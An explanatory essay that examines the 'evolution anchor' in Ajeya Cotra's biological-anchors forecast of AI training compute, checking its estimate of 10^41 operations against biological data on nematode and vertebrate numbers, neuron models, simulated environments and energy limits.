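# Biologists' objections to treating evolutionary history as a compute budget for AI

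## What the evolution anchor claims and who objects to it

The evolution anchor is an estimate that animal nervous systems have performed about 10^41 arithmetic operations since neurons first evolved. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, offered it in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, as one of six guides to how much computation it would take to train a transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) model. She defines this as a computer program whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Many people who plan for advanced AI read her draft. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a survey of the sources to which people defer on AI timelines, in which Cotra's draft came second, behind "inside view", meaning the respondents' own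 reasoning.

The figure matters mainly because of what forecasters infer from it. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of brains, so if 10^41 operations were enough for that, engineers who know what they want should need no more. This inference, which sounds like common sense, depends on claims about evolution that biologists have long studied for reasons unrelated to AI.

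### Computation, selection and chance

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed rather than total computation. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They usually do this by gradient descent, in which a computer calculates, for every parameter at once, which direction of change would reduce the model's error, then shifts each one slightly in that direction. Cotra estimates that AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, which is eighteen orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

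Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in inherited traits and those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that increase the number of offspring become more common. Biologists call an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations its fitness. The definition uses expected offspring because a well-adapted animal can still drown before it breeds. Such accidents also change how common a gene is, which biologists call genetic drift. Drift is strongest in small populations, where a few unlucky deaths can eliminate a useful variant. A mutation that improves learning will therefore tend to spread only if it also raises fitness, and even then chance may eliminate it while it is still rare.

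Cotra's comparison treats evolution as a search. Each animal is a trial of one genome, and the activity of its nervous system counts as part of the compute used in that trial.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra wanted to know how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she drew comparisons with the human brain, the one available example of general intelligence. The comparisons differ in what they count as the brain's "training". Three start from the brain's processing speed and extrapolate from existing neural networks. These three differ in the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt.

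| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
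| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor correctly describes the minimum requirement. The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that the true requirement is larger than any anchor predicts. A summary from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

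Cotra gives a 10% chance that training would take roughly as much computation as evolution did, and a separate 10% chance that it would take more. She is therefore about 90% confident that evolution's amount or less would be enough. She thinks a 25% chance that more is needed is defensible, but she does not see how anyone would defend 50%.

She gives three reasons. First, machine learning had already made substantial progress on tasks that animals were strongly selected for, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with far less computation than evolution used. By her figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history, so if engineers' methods were no better than evolution's, the program should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. Second, engineers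 could improve on nature in obvious ways, such as using smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability. Third, a training run of 10^41 FLOP would be so far beyond anything affordable that she thinks even experts could hardly be confident it would fail.

Cotra gives a 10% probability that the compute requirement exceeds the evolution anchor. When she converts FLOP into dates, she assumes that in that case nobody will build transformative AI this century, which caps its probability by 2100 at 90%. Raising the 10% to 25%, which she calls defensible, would lower the cap to 75%. Cotra says she spent less time thinking about the evolution anchor than about any of the other five hypotheses.

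### An estimate and a soft upper limit

Cotra introduces the anchor as an estimate that training should take about as much compute as evolution did, on the assumption that human methods are about as efficient as natural selection. But her 90% is the probability that training will take no more than that amount. Ahuja and Schmidt call this amount a "soft upper bound" because training will probably not exceed it, but could.

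Her probability distribution for the anchor combines the two. She centred it on the total but gave it a long tail towards smaller numbers, to reflect the view that evolution's budget would be enough and that much less might be. She saw a case for moving the whole distribution lower, but left it where it was partly to compensate for computation she might have missed, such as in the precursors of true neurons.

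Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relied mainly on the evolution anchor as an upper limit. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", because machine learning makes progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. He also uses it to answer people who think human brains reason in some way that no present-day AI can match. Whatever is special about human brains, he argues, a developer should be able to rediscover it by re-running the whole history of natural selection. Even on this analysis, Cotra's model gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. In a companion essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he concedes most of the usual criticisms of the framework and says he values it for ruling dates in or out. He would be "significantly surprised" if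 transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, partly because it should by then be affordable to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined.

Which objections matter depends on whether 10^41 is used as an estimate of the compute AI requires or as an upper limit on it. Showing that evolution was wasteful undermines the estimate, because the true requirement is then probably far below 10^41, but it doesn't undermine the limit. A critic of the limit has to show that the true requirement might be above 10^41.

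### Older versions of the argument

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that animal intelligence should encourage engineers, just as flying animals had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and that if evolution can do it, people can probably build human-level AI before long. Neither argument includes a number. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes both men and distinguishes two arguments that are easy to confuse.

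Shulman and Bostrom's *argument from problem difficulty* uses evolution as evidence about how hard it is to design intelligence. If a blind process found a design without extraordinary luck, workable designs cannot be very rare or very hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by whatever method suits them. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this last step needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems, and a person who was optimistic enough about engineers would not need the evidence from evolution.

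The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* holds that if computers became fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection in human ancestry within a human timescale, a genetic algorithm should reach comparable results. A genetic algorithm is a program that imitates selection by generating variants of a design, testing them and breeding from the best. This argument depends on the amount of computation required, which Shulman and Bostrom estimated by counting neurons, mostly those of insects. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. (These are speeds, so they cannot be compared directly with Cotra's total.) The fastest supercomputer of the day ran at 10^16. They concluded that even a century of Moore's law, the long-standing trend towards cheaper computation, would not close the gap, and that the argument therefore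 depends on how much computation a better search method could save. They did not know whether the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Cotra's anchor draws on both arguments. Her figure of 10^41 FLOP belongs to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, since it is the compute needed to run the nervous systems in a simulated rerun of evolution. But her forecast is about the training methods of 2020, so she also needs something like the argument from problem difficulty to apply the figure to gradient descent.

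### Three premises

Treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit on the compute needed for AI requires three premises. The total must include all the computation that evolution needed (the count premise). A second run of evolution with the same resources must be likely to succeed too (the repeatability premise). The methods that engineers design must be at least as efficient as natural selection (the efficiency premise). If all three hold, a rerun would probably succeed with 10^41 FLOP, and engineers could do at least as well.

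The count premise fails if the total omits something indispensable. Animals lived in a physical world that did not have to be computed, but a developer who simulated only their neurons would have nothing for those neurons to respond to. Objections about bodies, environments and the chemistry of cells all challenge the premise in this way. An objection that much of the counted computation was irrelevant to intelligence suggests instead that the total is too large, which is a problem if the total is meant as an estimate but not if it is meant as an upper limit.

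Repeatability depends on how much luck evolution needed to produce human-level intelligence. If only one Earth-like planet in a million ever produced it, a developer should expect to need about a million reruns, or 10^47 FLOP in total, yet the evidence on Earth could look much the same as it does now. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it succeeds on only one planet in 10^1000. Both of their arguments assume that evolving human intelligence was "non-hard", which plays the same role as repeatability does in Cotra's argument. Biologists' work on drift and on contingency, the dependence of evolutionary outcomes on earlier accidents, is more relevant to this assumption than to any other.

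The efficiency premise looks the safest, since engineers know what they are aiming for. It could still fail if gradient descent gets stuck where evolving populations did not. Cotra describes a version of this in which every transformative model sits among astronomically many bad solutions, and any search researchers try ends in one of those. Engineers could fall back on simulating natural selection, but that would take all the computation evolution required, including the simulation of bodies and surroundings, so it doesn't help anyone who has already given up the count premise.

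### The critics

Ahuja and Schmidt collected published criticisms in 2023 as part of a mentorship programme. They spent about three hours looking and do not claim to have found everything. Their table lists six critics: Jennifer Lin, Nuño Sempere, Ege Erdil, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marius Hobbhahn and the blogger meanderingmoose.

Most of the six think that Cotra left something out. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that a literal rerun of evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so a rerun would also have to compute the world that supplies them, and he does not know whether that world could be as crude as a video game or would have to resemble a planet. He expects this to change most readers' timelines only slightly. Cotra partly answers the objection by assuming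 access to suitable data and environments when she gives a 10% chance of a larger requirement. The blogger meanderingmoose, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, goes further and denies that neural activity has any special standing in evolution, on the grounds that selection acts on whole organisms, so the work of a heart or a gut counts as much as that of a brain. Erdil offers a much larger total based on the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. He also raises the problem of luck, for which Ahuja and Schmidt allow up to six further orders of magnitude.

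Rerunning evolution requires a space of possible designs to search. In *Biological anchors external review*, Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify a space that both contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently. Without such a space, she suggests, the anchor may not serve as a limit.

Hobbhahn objects from the opposite direction. He considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, which leaves the limit unchanged. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, rejects the whole method because he expects new paradigms to make such calculations irrelevant. Karnofsky answered him in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, again by distinguishing bounds from predictions. Quintin Pope sometimes comes up in the same discussions. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he calls evolution "a very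 bad reference class" for AI training, but he is disputing a forecast of sudden jumps in AI capability, not Cotra's total.

None of these people writes as an evolutionary biologist. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* appeared in 2026, after Cotra's central date had come to look about twenty years too late. It reviewed criticism from Yudkowsky, Hobbhahn and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who thought the forecast mostly restated Moore's law. They don't write as evolutionary biologists either, and no evolutionary biologist appears to have published an objection to Cotra's figure by name. Biologists have written a great deal about drift, contingency and the paths open to selection, but their subject was evolution. Turning their findings into an argument about the compute needed to train a machine takes a further step, which they did not take.

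## How the figure of 10^41 operations was reached

Cotra multiplied three rounded numbers: the time since the first neurons appeared, the number of animals alive at any moment, and the operations per second that each animal's nervous system performed.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The animal in this product is a nematode, or roundworm, typically about a millimetre long. In Cotra's calculation, all nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and 7 billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24. But for most of the past there were few humans or none, while tiny animals have probably always been abundant, so she used the nematode as the "average ancestor". Nematodes are distant cousins of humans rather than ancestors, and whether cousins' nervous systems belong in the total is a separate question from how much they computed.

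Cotra called these inputs rough best guesses and expected that more research could easily improve them.

### The age of the first neurons

Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra reasoned that the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from the other eukaryotes, the group that also includes plants and fungi. She took the date of the split, about 600 million years ago, from TimeTree, an online database of when groups of organisms diverged. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. A few lines later she refers to "~1 billion years of evolutionary history", which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt, restating her inputs, put the first neurons "about 1E9 years ago, or 1E16 seconds", although a billion years is about three times as long as 10^16 seconds. Undoing the rounding would nearly double the total and using a billion years would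 triple it, so either change would be less than one order of magnitude.

The date also marks the origin of animals rather than of neurons. Sponges and placozoans (flat animals a few millimetres across) have no neurons. If the earliest animals also lacked them, neurons are younger than animals and Cotra's starting point is too early. It could instead be too late. Molecular clocks, which estimate when two lineages split from the differences that have built up in their DNA, often put the origin of animals well before the oldest clear animal fossils, so animals may be more than 600 million years old.

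Biologists also dispute whether neurons evolved only once. Comb jellies, a group of gelatinous sea animals, have neurons, but some genetic analyses suggest that they split from all other animals before sponges, which have no neurons, did. If so, either neurons evolved twice, or they evolved once and the ancestors of sponges and placozoans lost them. A single origin would make neurons about as old as animals, as Cotra assumed. The dispute matters a good deal to whether evolution would produce brains again, but it hardly affects the operation count because comb jellies are a minute fraction of the world's animals.

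### How many nematodes there are, and were

Cotra took her nematode population from *How many wild animals are there*, a Reducing Suffering blog post that gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22. Its writer calls the figures "my own amateur estimates". The writer assumed 10^5 to 10^8 nematodes per square metre of soil and multiplied by 10^14 square metres of biologically productive land to get 10^19 to 10^22, then assumed a similar number for the sea. Cotra used the middle of the published range, 10^21. The biologists Bar-On, Phillips and Milo reached the same round number in a 2018 survey of the world's living matter that the post also reproduces.

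In 2019, van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues published a much better estimate of soil nematode numbers in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They compiled microscope counts from 6,759 soil samples, covering every continent, and trained a statistical model on 73 global maps of climate, soil and vegetation to predict densities in unsampled places. They estimate that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soils hold (4.4 ± 0.64) × 10^20 nematodes. The model is unreliable for any single location, and the team warns that its accuracy tests may be too favourable, but errors at individual sites partly cancel in a global sum.

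The sea floor adds less than the blog post assumed. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* estimates that it holds 9 × 10^19 tiny animals, most of them nematodes, based on a survey of 128 studies of sea-floor animals, weighted by how much of the ocean lies at each depth. Soil and sea floor together hold about 5.3 × 10^20, roughly half of Cotra's figure. Nematodes also live deeper in the soil, on plants and inside other animals, so 10^21 is still a reasonable round number for the present day.

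The estimate is harder to defend as an average over 600 million years. Cotra thought the population of animals with tiny nervous systems had probably stayed similar, but offered no evidence from the past. The soil census gives some reason to doubt this. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that soil properties, including organic carbon content, affect nematode numbers far more than climate does. A typical tundra sample had 2,329 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil, compared with 81 in a typical hot-desert sample, and sub-Arctic regions hold 38% of all soil nematodes. Carbon-rich soils need plants, which colonised the land only about 470 million years ago, so before then the land can have added very little to the population. For long periods since, the Earth has been too warm to have much tundra.

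If land nematodes make up about four-fifths of the population today and were absent for the first fifth of the 600 million years because there were no soils, the total falls by less than 20%. It would fall by a full order of magnitude only if the average population over the whole period had been a tenth of today's.

Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that history in two ways, measured in neuron-years (one neuron alive for one year). The first estimate assumes that the world has had as many neurons as it does now since insects evolved 470 million years ago, and leaves out all earlier years. This gives 1.1 × 10^32 neuron-years. The second scales the number of neurons with a published estimate of the total mass of plants and animals over time, which gives 6.8 × 10^32. The two results differ by a factor of about six, although they rest on quite different assumptions about the past. Both estimates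 are crude, and the second assumes that the number of neurons kept pace with the mass of living things, most of which is plants.

### From 7,500 synapses to 10,000 operations per second

For the third input, Cotra used *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a long-studied nematode with 302 neurons. It seems to be a fair representative because it is about a millimetre long, close to the average for sea-floor nematodes according to Eukaryote Writes Blog, and BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* lists under 300 neurons for the smallest nematodes and rotifers.

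In a footnote, Cotra says *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. She does not show how she converts synapses to FLOP/s, but her figures for humans suggest a method. She estimates that the human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, or one to ten operations per synapse per second. At the same rate, 7,500 synapses would perform 7,500 to 75,000 operations per second. Her figure of 10,000 FLOP/s is near the bottom of that range and amounts to about 33 FLOP/s for each of the worm's 302 neurons.

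Anatomists can count neurons and synapses, but the number of operations needed to simulate a neuron depends on how faithfully a computer has to imitate it. Shulman and Bostrom list the options. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million. A model that divides each neuron into many connected compartments needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin-Huxley. Models that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model. For the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, the estimates range from 300 to 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Cotra's figure of 10,000 is towards the low end.

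At Cotra's rate of 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the neuron-years come to between 1.1 × 10^41 and 7 × 10^41 FLOP, which agrees well with her total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversion uses her own rate. The two counts were also not completely independent, since Paul Christiano, who commissioned the neuron count, was a technical adviser on Cotra's report. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, and got upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. An upper bound on what all that energy could have computed should not be smaller than a count of what neurons alone did compute, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. However, the bounds fall below 10^41 by a factor of only two to five, which is small given how uncertain these quantities are.

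Treating the nematode as the typical animal creates a larger problem. Cotra compared nematodes with humans and did not consider fish. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog, fish have between 4 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 neurons in total, not far short of the nematode total, and each fish neuron may perform many more operations. By Cotra's figures, a human neuron performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, some 300 times as much as a nematode's, because it has many more synapses. If fish neurons worked at the human rate, the fish alive today would perform at least 40 times as many operations per second as all the nematodes. At that rate, the 1.5 × 10^31 to 5.3 × 10^31 neuron-years that the blog estimates for vertebrates over their whole history would add between 5 × 10^42 and 2 × 10^43 FLOP.

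The human rate is probably too high for fish. The number of neurons is also uncertain, because the blogger knew of counts for only one or two fish species. But even at a hundredth of the human rate, vertebrates would add between half and nearly twice Cotra's total. Counting only nematodes may therefore leave out most of the computation that animals performed.

### Shulman and Bostrom's count

Shulman and Bostrom started with 10^19 insects and assumed that each had 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which made 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They deliberately chose a high figure, knowing that most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons.

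Judging by later estimates, Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 neurons for all animals is probably 10 to 100 times too large. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) compiles about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and also estimates about 10^19 soil arthropods, to within a factor of two. But more than 95% of these are mites and springtails, most of them far smaller than a fruit fly. Nobody seems to have counted a springtail's neurons, but Eukaryote Writes Blog repeats an estimate of 5,800, scaled down from the fruit fly by body size. If each mite and springtail has that many neurons and each of the other soil arthropods has as many as a fruit fly, together they have about 10^23, a tenth of Shulman and Bostrom's corresponding figure. The blog's total for all animals is between 10^23 and 10^24.

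To simulate their billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than real time, so it needs a speed of 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying that speed by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total number of operations that can be compared with Cotra's.

| Neuron model | Cost per neuron (FLOP/s) | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
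|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The paper's inputs reproduce the top of its published range, 10^44, but they give 10^34 for the bottom, where the paper has 10^31. The lower figure would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of an operation per second, far less than in any model the paper mentions.

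The error affects their argument that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. They say that computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about 15 orders of magnitude in a century. Starting from the 10^16 FLOP/s of 2012, that would reach about 10^31. This is the lower end of their published range, so by those figures a century would just suffice. With the corrected lower end of 10^34, their conclusion follows, because even the least demanding simulation would need a computer a thousand times faster than a century of growth would provide. They thought more hardware or longer runs might add a few orders of magnitude, so for that simulation the shortfall might not be permanent.

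The correction also affects the comparison with Cotra. The published range converts to a total of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which includes her 10^41. The corrected range starts at 3 × 10^41, so her figure falls just below the lowest case. Part of the difference comes from inputs that biologists can check. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 33 times as many neurons as Cotra's 10^21 nematodes would have, and their billion years is about three times her 10^16 seconds. Together these account for a factor of 100. The rest comes from the choice of neuron model.

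### Which input matters most

The table below changes one part of Cotra's calculation at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Original value | Alternative | Resulting total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10^16 seconds | 470 million to 1 billion years | 1.5 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^41 |
| Nematodes alive at once | 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^40 to 10^42 |
| Animals counted | Nematodes only | Vertebrates added, at 1% to 100% of the human rate per neuron | 1.5 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^43 |
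| Operations per nematode | 10^4 FLOP/s | 300 to 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^39 to 4 × 10^49 |

Better dates could change the total by a factor of about three, and better censuses by perhaps ten in either direction. So far the corrections happen to cancel. Replacing Cotra's rounded duration with the full 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, and her 10^21 nematodes with the 5.3 × 10^20 counted in soil and on the sea floor, again gives 10^41. At the pace of progress that Shulman and Bostrom reported, a tenfold error in the number of nematodes would shift the date when a given simulation becomes affordable by about seven years.

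Zoologists could change the estimate more by counting neurons and synapses in the small fish of the open ocean. If the neurons of these fish resemble human neurons, the total rises about a hundredfold. Vertebrates, the group that includes the human line, would then have performed far more than 10^41 operations, so that figure could not serve as an upper limit.

The amount of computation assigned to each neuron can change the total by ten orders of magnitude, and a census cannot determine the right amount. Physiologists could narrow the range by finding the least computation needed to model the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* so that a simulated worm moves, feeds and learns as the real one does. A higher figure per neuron would also affect Cotra's other five anchors, because she based them on an estimate of the human brain's speed, and if a worm's neurons need a more detailed model, human neurons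 presumably do too. By her figures, evolution performed about 10^17 times as much computation as one human brain does by the age of 32. If the figure for every neuron rose by the same factor, that ratio would stay the same and the whole set of forecasts would move later.

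## Computation in bodies, environments and cells

Cotra's total covers only the computation done by nervous systems. How far it falls short of the computation needed to rerun evolution depends on how much of the animals' bodies and surroundings a developer would also have to simulate.

### Why neurons need a world

Sempere compares a rerun of evolution with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. To run AlphaGo, a computer has to work out what the neural network does and also keep track of the board, because the network's next move depends on the position. A Go board has only 361 points, so tracking it takes almost no computation. Simulating natural surroundings takes more, and a developer can't skip it by calculating only which neurons fired. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed Sempere's post, pointed out that nobody can know which neurons will fire without working out what is happening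 around the animal. A recording of the surroundings wouldn't be enough either, because what an animal senses next depends on what it does, as when the direction a worm turns changes what it smells.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of her review, Lin thinks a rerun of evolution would also need a complex environment resembling the Earth's and a way of connecting brains to it, such as simulated sense organs and limbs. Judging by the state of virtual reality, she doesn't expect the environment to delay developers. She thinks running it could take a significant fraction of the total computation, but doesn't estimate how much. A fraction of one half would only double the total, while 99.9% would raise it a thousandfold.

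For all six of her anchors, Cotra assumed that running the model would account for nearly all the computation used in training, and she added nothing for its environment. That is reasonable for a model that learns from text, images or video, which take very little computation to process. She was less sure about simulated worlds, but observed that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. If the same ratio held for evolution, her total would double, which would still leave it at about 10^41 FLOP. But those programs are far larger than a worm's nervous system, so the ratio may not hold for evolution.

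### One world for everyone, or one for each worm

Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the extra computation needed to simulate an environment, using two kinds of world that Sempere had suggested. The first is Minecraft, a block-based video game that needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The second is a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere on a supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They multiplied each speed by 10^16 seconds and got 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Even the larger figure is 250 billion times smaller than the anchor's 10^41 FLOP, so they did not change the anchor.

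Their figure for the atmosphere is too high. The supercomputer simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 operations, so simulating a billion years at the same resolution would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Sempere also mentions a weather-forecasting computer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and cost £1.2 billion. Running it for the whole 10^16 seconds would add less than 10^33 FLOP.

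However, these estimates cover only one simulated world, shared by all the animals. If 10^21 nematodes share one copy of Minecraft, each gets one operation every 63 years. With the atmospheric simulation, each gets one about every nine months, which is longer than many nematodes live. The estimates show that simulating weather takes little compute, but not how much it would take to give 10^21 animals something to smell, touch and eat.

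In Cotra's calculation, a nematode's neurons perform 10^4 FLOP/s, so simulating the environment will account for most of the total if it takes more than 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. That is very little computation. Suppose a computer divides the space around a worm into a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells and tracks the concentration of one chemical in each. Updating the 1,000 cells ten times a second, at one operation per cell, already takes 10^4 FLOP/s. Adding temperature, moisture, the bacteria the worm feeds on or the bending of its body would take the simulation above that figure.

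Sempere reports that Misha Yagudin, another reviewer of the post, suggested in conversation a scale for judging how much such a computing requirement would matter. The table applies the scale to Cotra's nematodes.

| Cost of environment relative to neurons | Cost per nematode (FLOP/s) | Total for a rerun (FLOP) | Yagudin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10^3 | 1.1 × 10^41 | Within the model's precision |
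| Equal | 10^4 | 2 × 10^41 | Concerning |
| 10 times | 10^5 | 10^42 | A mistake |
| 10^10 times | 10^14 | 10^51 | A disaster |

A separate copy of Minecraft for every worm would take 50 million times as much computation as the neurons and bring the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A worm needs much less than that, since over nine-tenths of the game's hardware budget is for the graphics card, and a worm without eyes doesn't need graphics. Neighbouring animals also share their surroundings, so it may be fairer to calculate the computation by area. If the environment gets as much computation as the neurons, 10^25 FLOP/s, there are about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The soil census by van den Hoogen and colleagues implies an average of about three million nematodes under each square metre of land, which leaves about 6,000 FLOP/s for each worm.

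The objection is much weaker for animals with large brains. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, running a separate copy of Minecraft for each brain would add only 0.05% to the compute. But her total consists of the smallest nervous systems, for which simulating the surroundings adds proportionally the most.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence might still evolve. They considered including only the detail that human senses can detect, but that would leave out microorganisms, which greatly influenced human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and animals, and therefore fewer mutations. They gave up partly because the project had begun to defeat its purpose. Evolution produced intelligence on the real Earth, but that does not guarantee it would do so in a simplified world that a developer considers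 good enough.

### Simulating every atom

The blogger meanderingmoose avoids having to decide what to leave out. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, he proposes to simulate evolution at the level of molecules, because DNA is what changes in evolution and DNA is a molecule. He takes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^60 FLOP. (The post prints 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a slip.)

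Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary, but it can be checked against an estimate of the Earth's biomass. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the mass of all living things at about 2 × 10^12 tonnes, which is roughly 2 × 10^41 atoms if most of it is water. The blogger's factors give 10^44 atoms, so he has allowed plenty for life. But the water in the Earth's seas, lakes and rivers contains about 10^47 atoms, a thousand times more than he allows for everything.

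The blogger acknowledges that one operation per atom per second is also far too few. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, because atoms vibrate so fast. At that rate his total would rise to at least 10^75 FLOP. So 10^60 FLOP isn't an upper limit on the compute needed for a molecular simulation, and nobody has shown that evolving intelligence requires one. The blogger doubts that AI developers will ever need so much compute, and he concludes that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

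### From sunlight to operations

Erdil estimated how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have powered. He used Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to a known value regardless of its earlier value. The earlier value can no longer be recovered from the bit, and the lost information has to leave the computer as heat. The minimum energy is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Operations that erase nothing can in principle use less.

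In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, Erdil started with 4 × 10^24 joules a year, about the amount of solar energy the Earth absorbs. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, this is enough to erase 10^47 bits a year. He then made four deductions.

| Deduction | Divide by | Remaining per year |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 10^2 | 10^45 bit erasures |
| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP |
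| Real systems use far more energy than the limit | 10^4 to 10^5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP |

Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. His ranges allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46.

Biologists and physicists have studied two of these deductions. Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate in *Natural Intelligence* that photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 of the 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reaching the Earth, which agrees with Erdil's factor of 100 to 1,000 for the share of energy that life uses. His allowance for inefficiency may be too large for the chemistry of cells. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* describes work by the biologist Chris Kempes and colleagues, who found that a cell uses less than ten times the energy of Landauer's limit when it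 adds an amino acid to a growing protein. If all the relevant processes were that efficient, Erdil's total would be 10^48 or 10^49 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought his use of the limit was far too generous and replaced it with the efficiency of a human being. They divided the brain's FLOP/s by the energy in a person's food and assumed that the average joule of sunlight produced no more computation than a joule of food does in a human. This gave them an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Their best guess was about 2 × 10^37.

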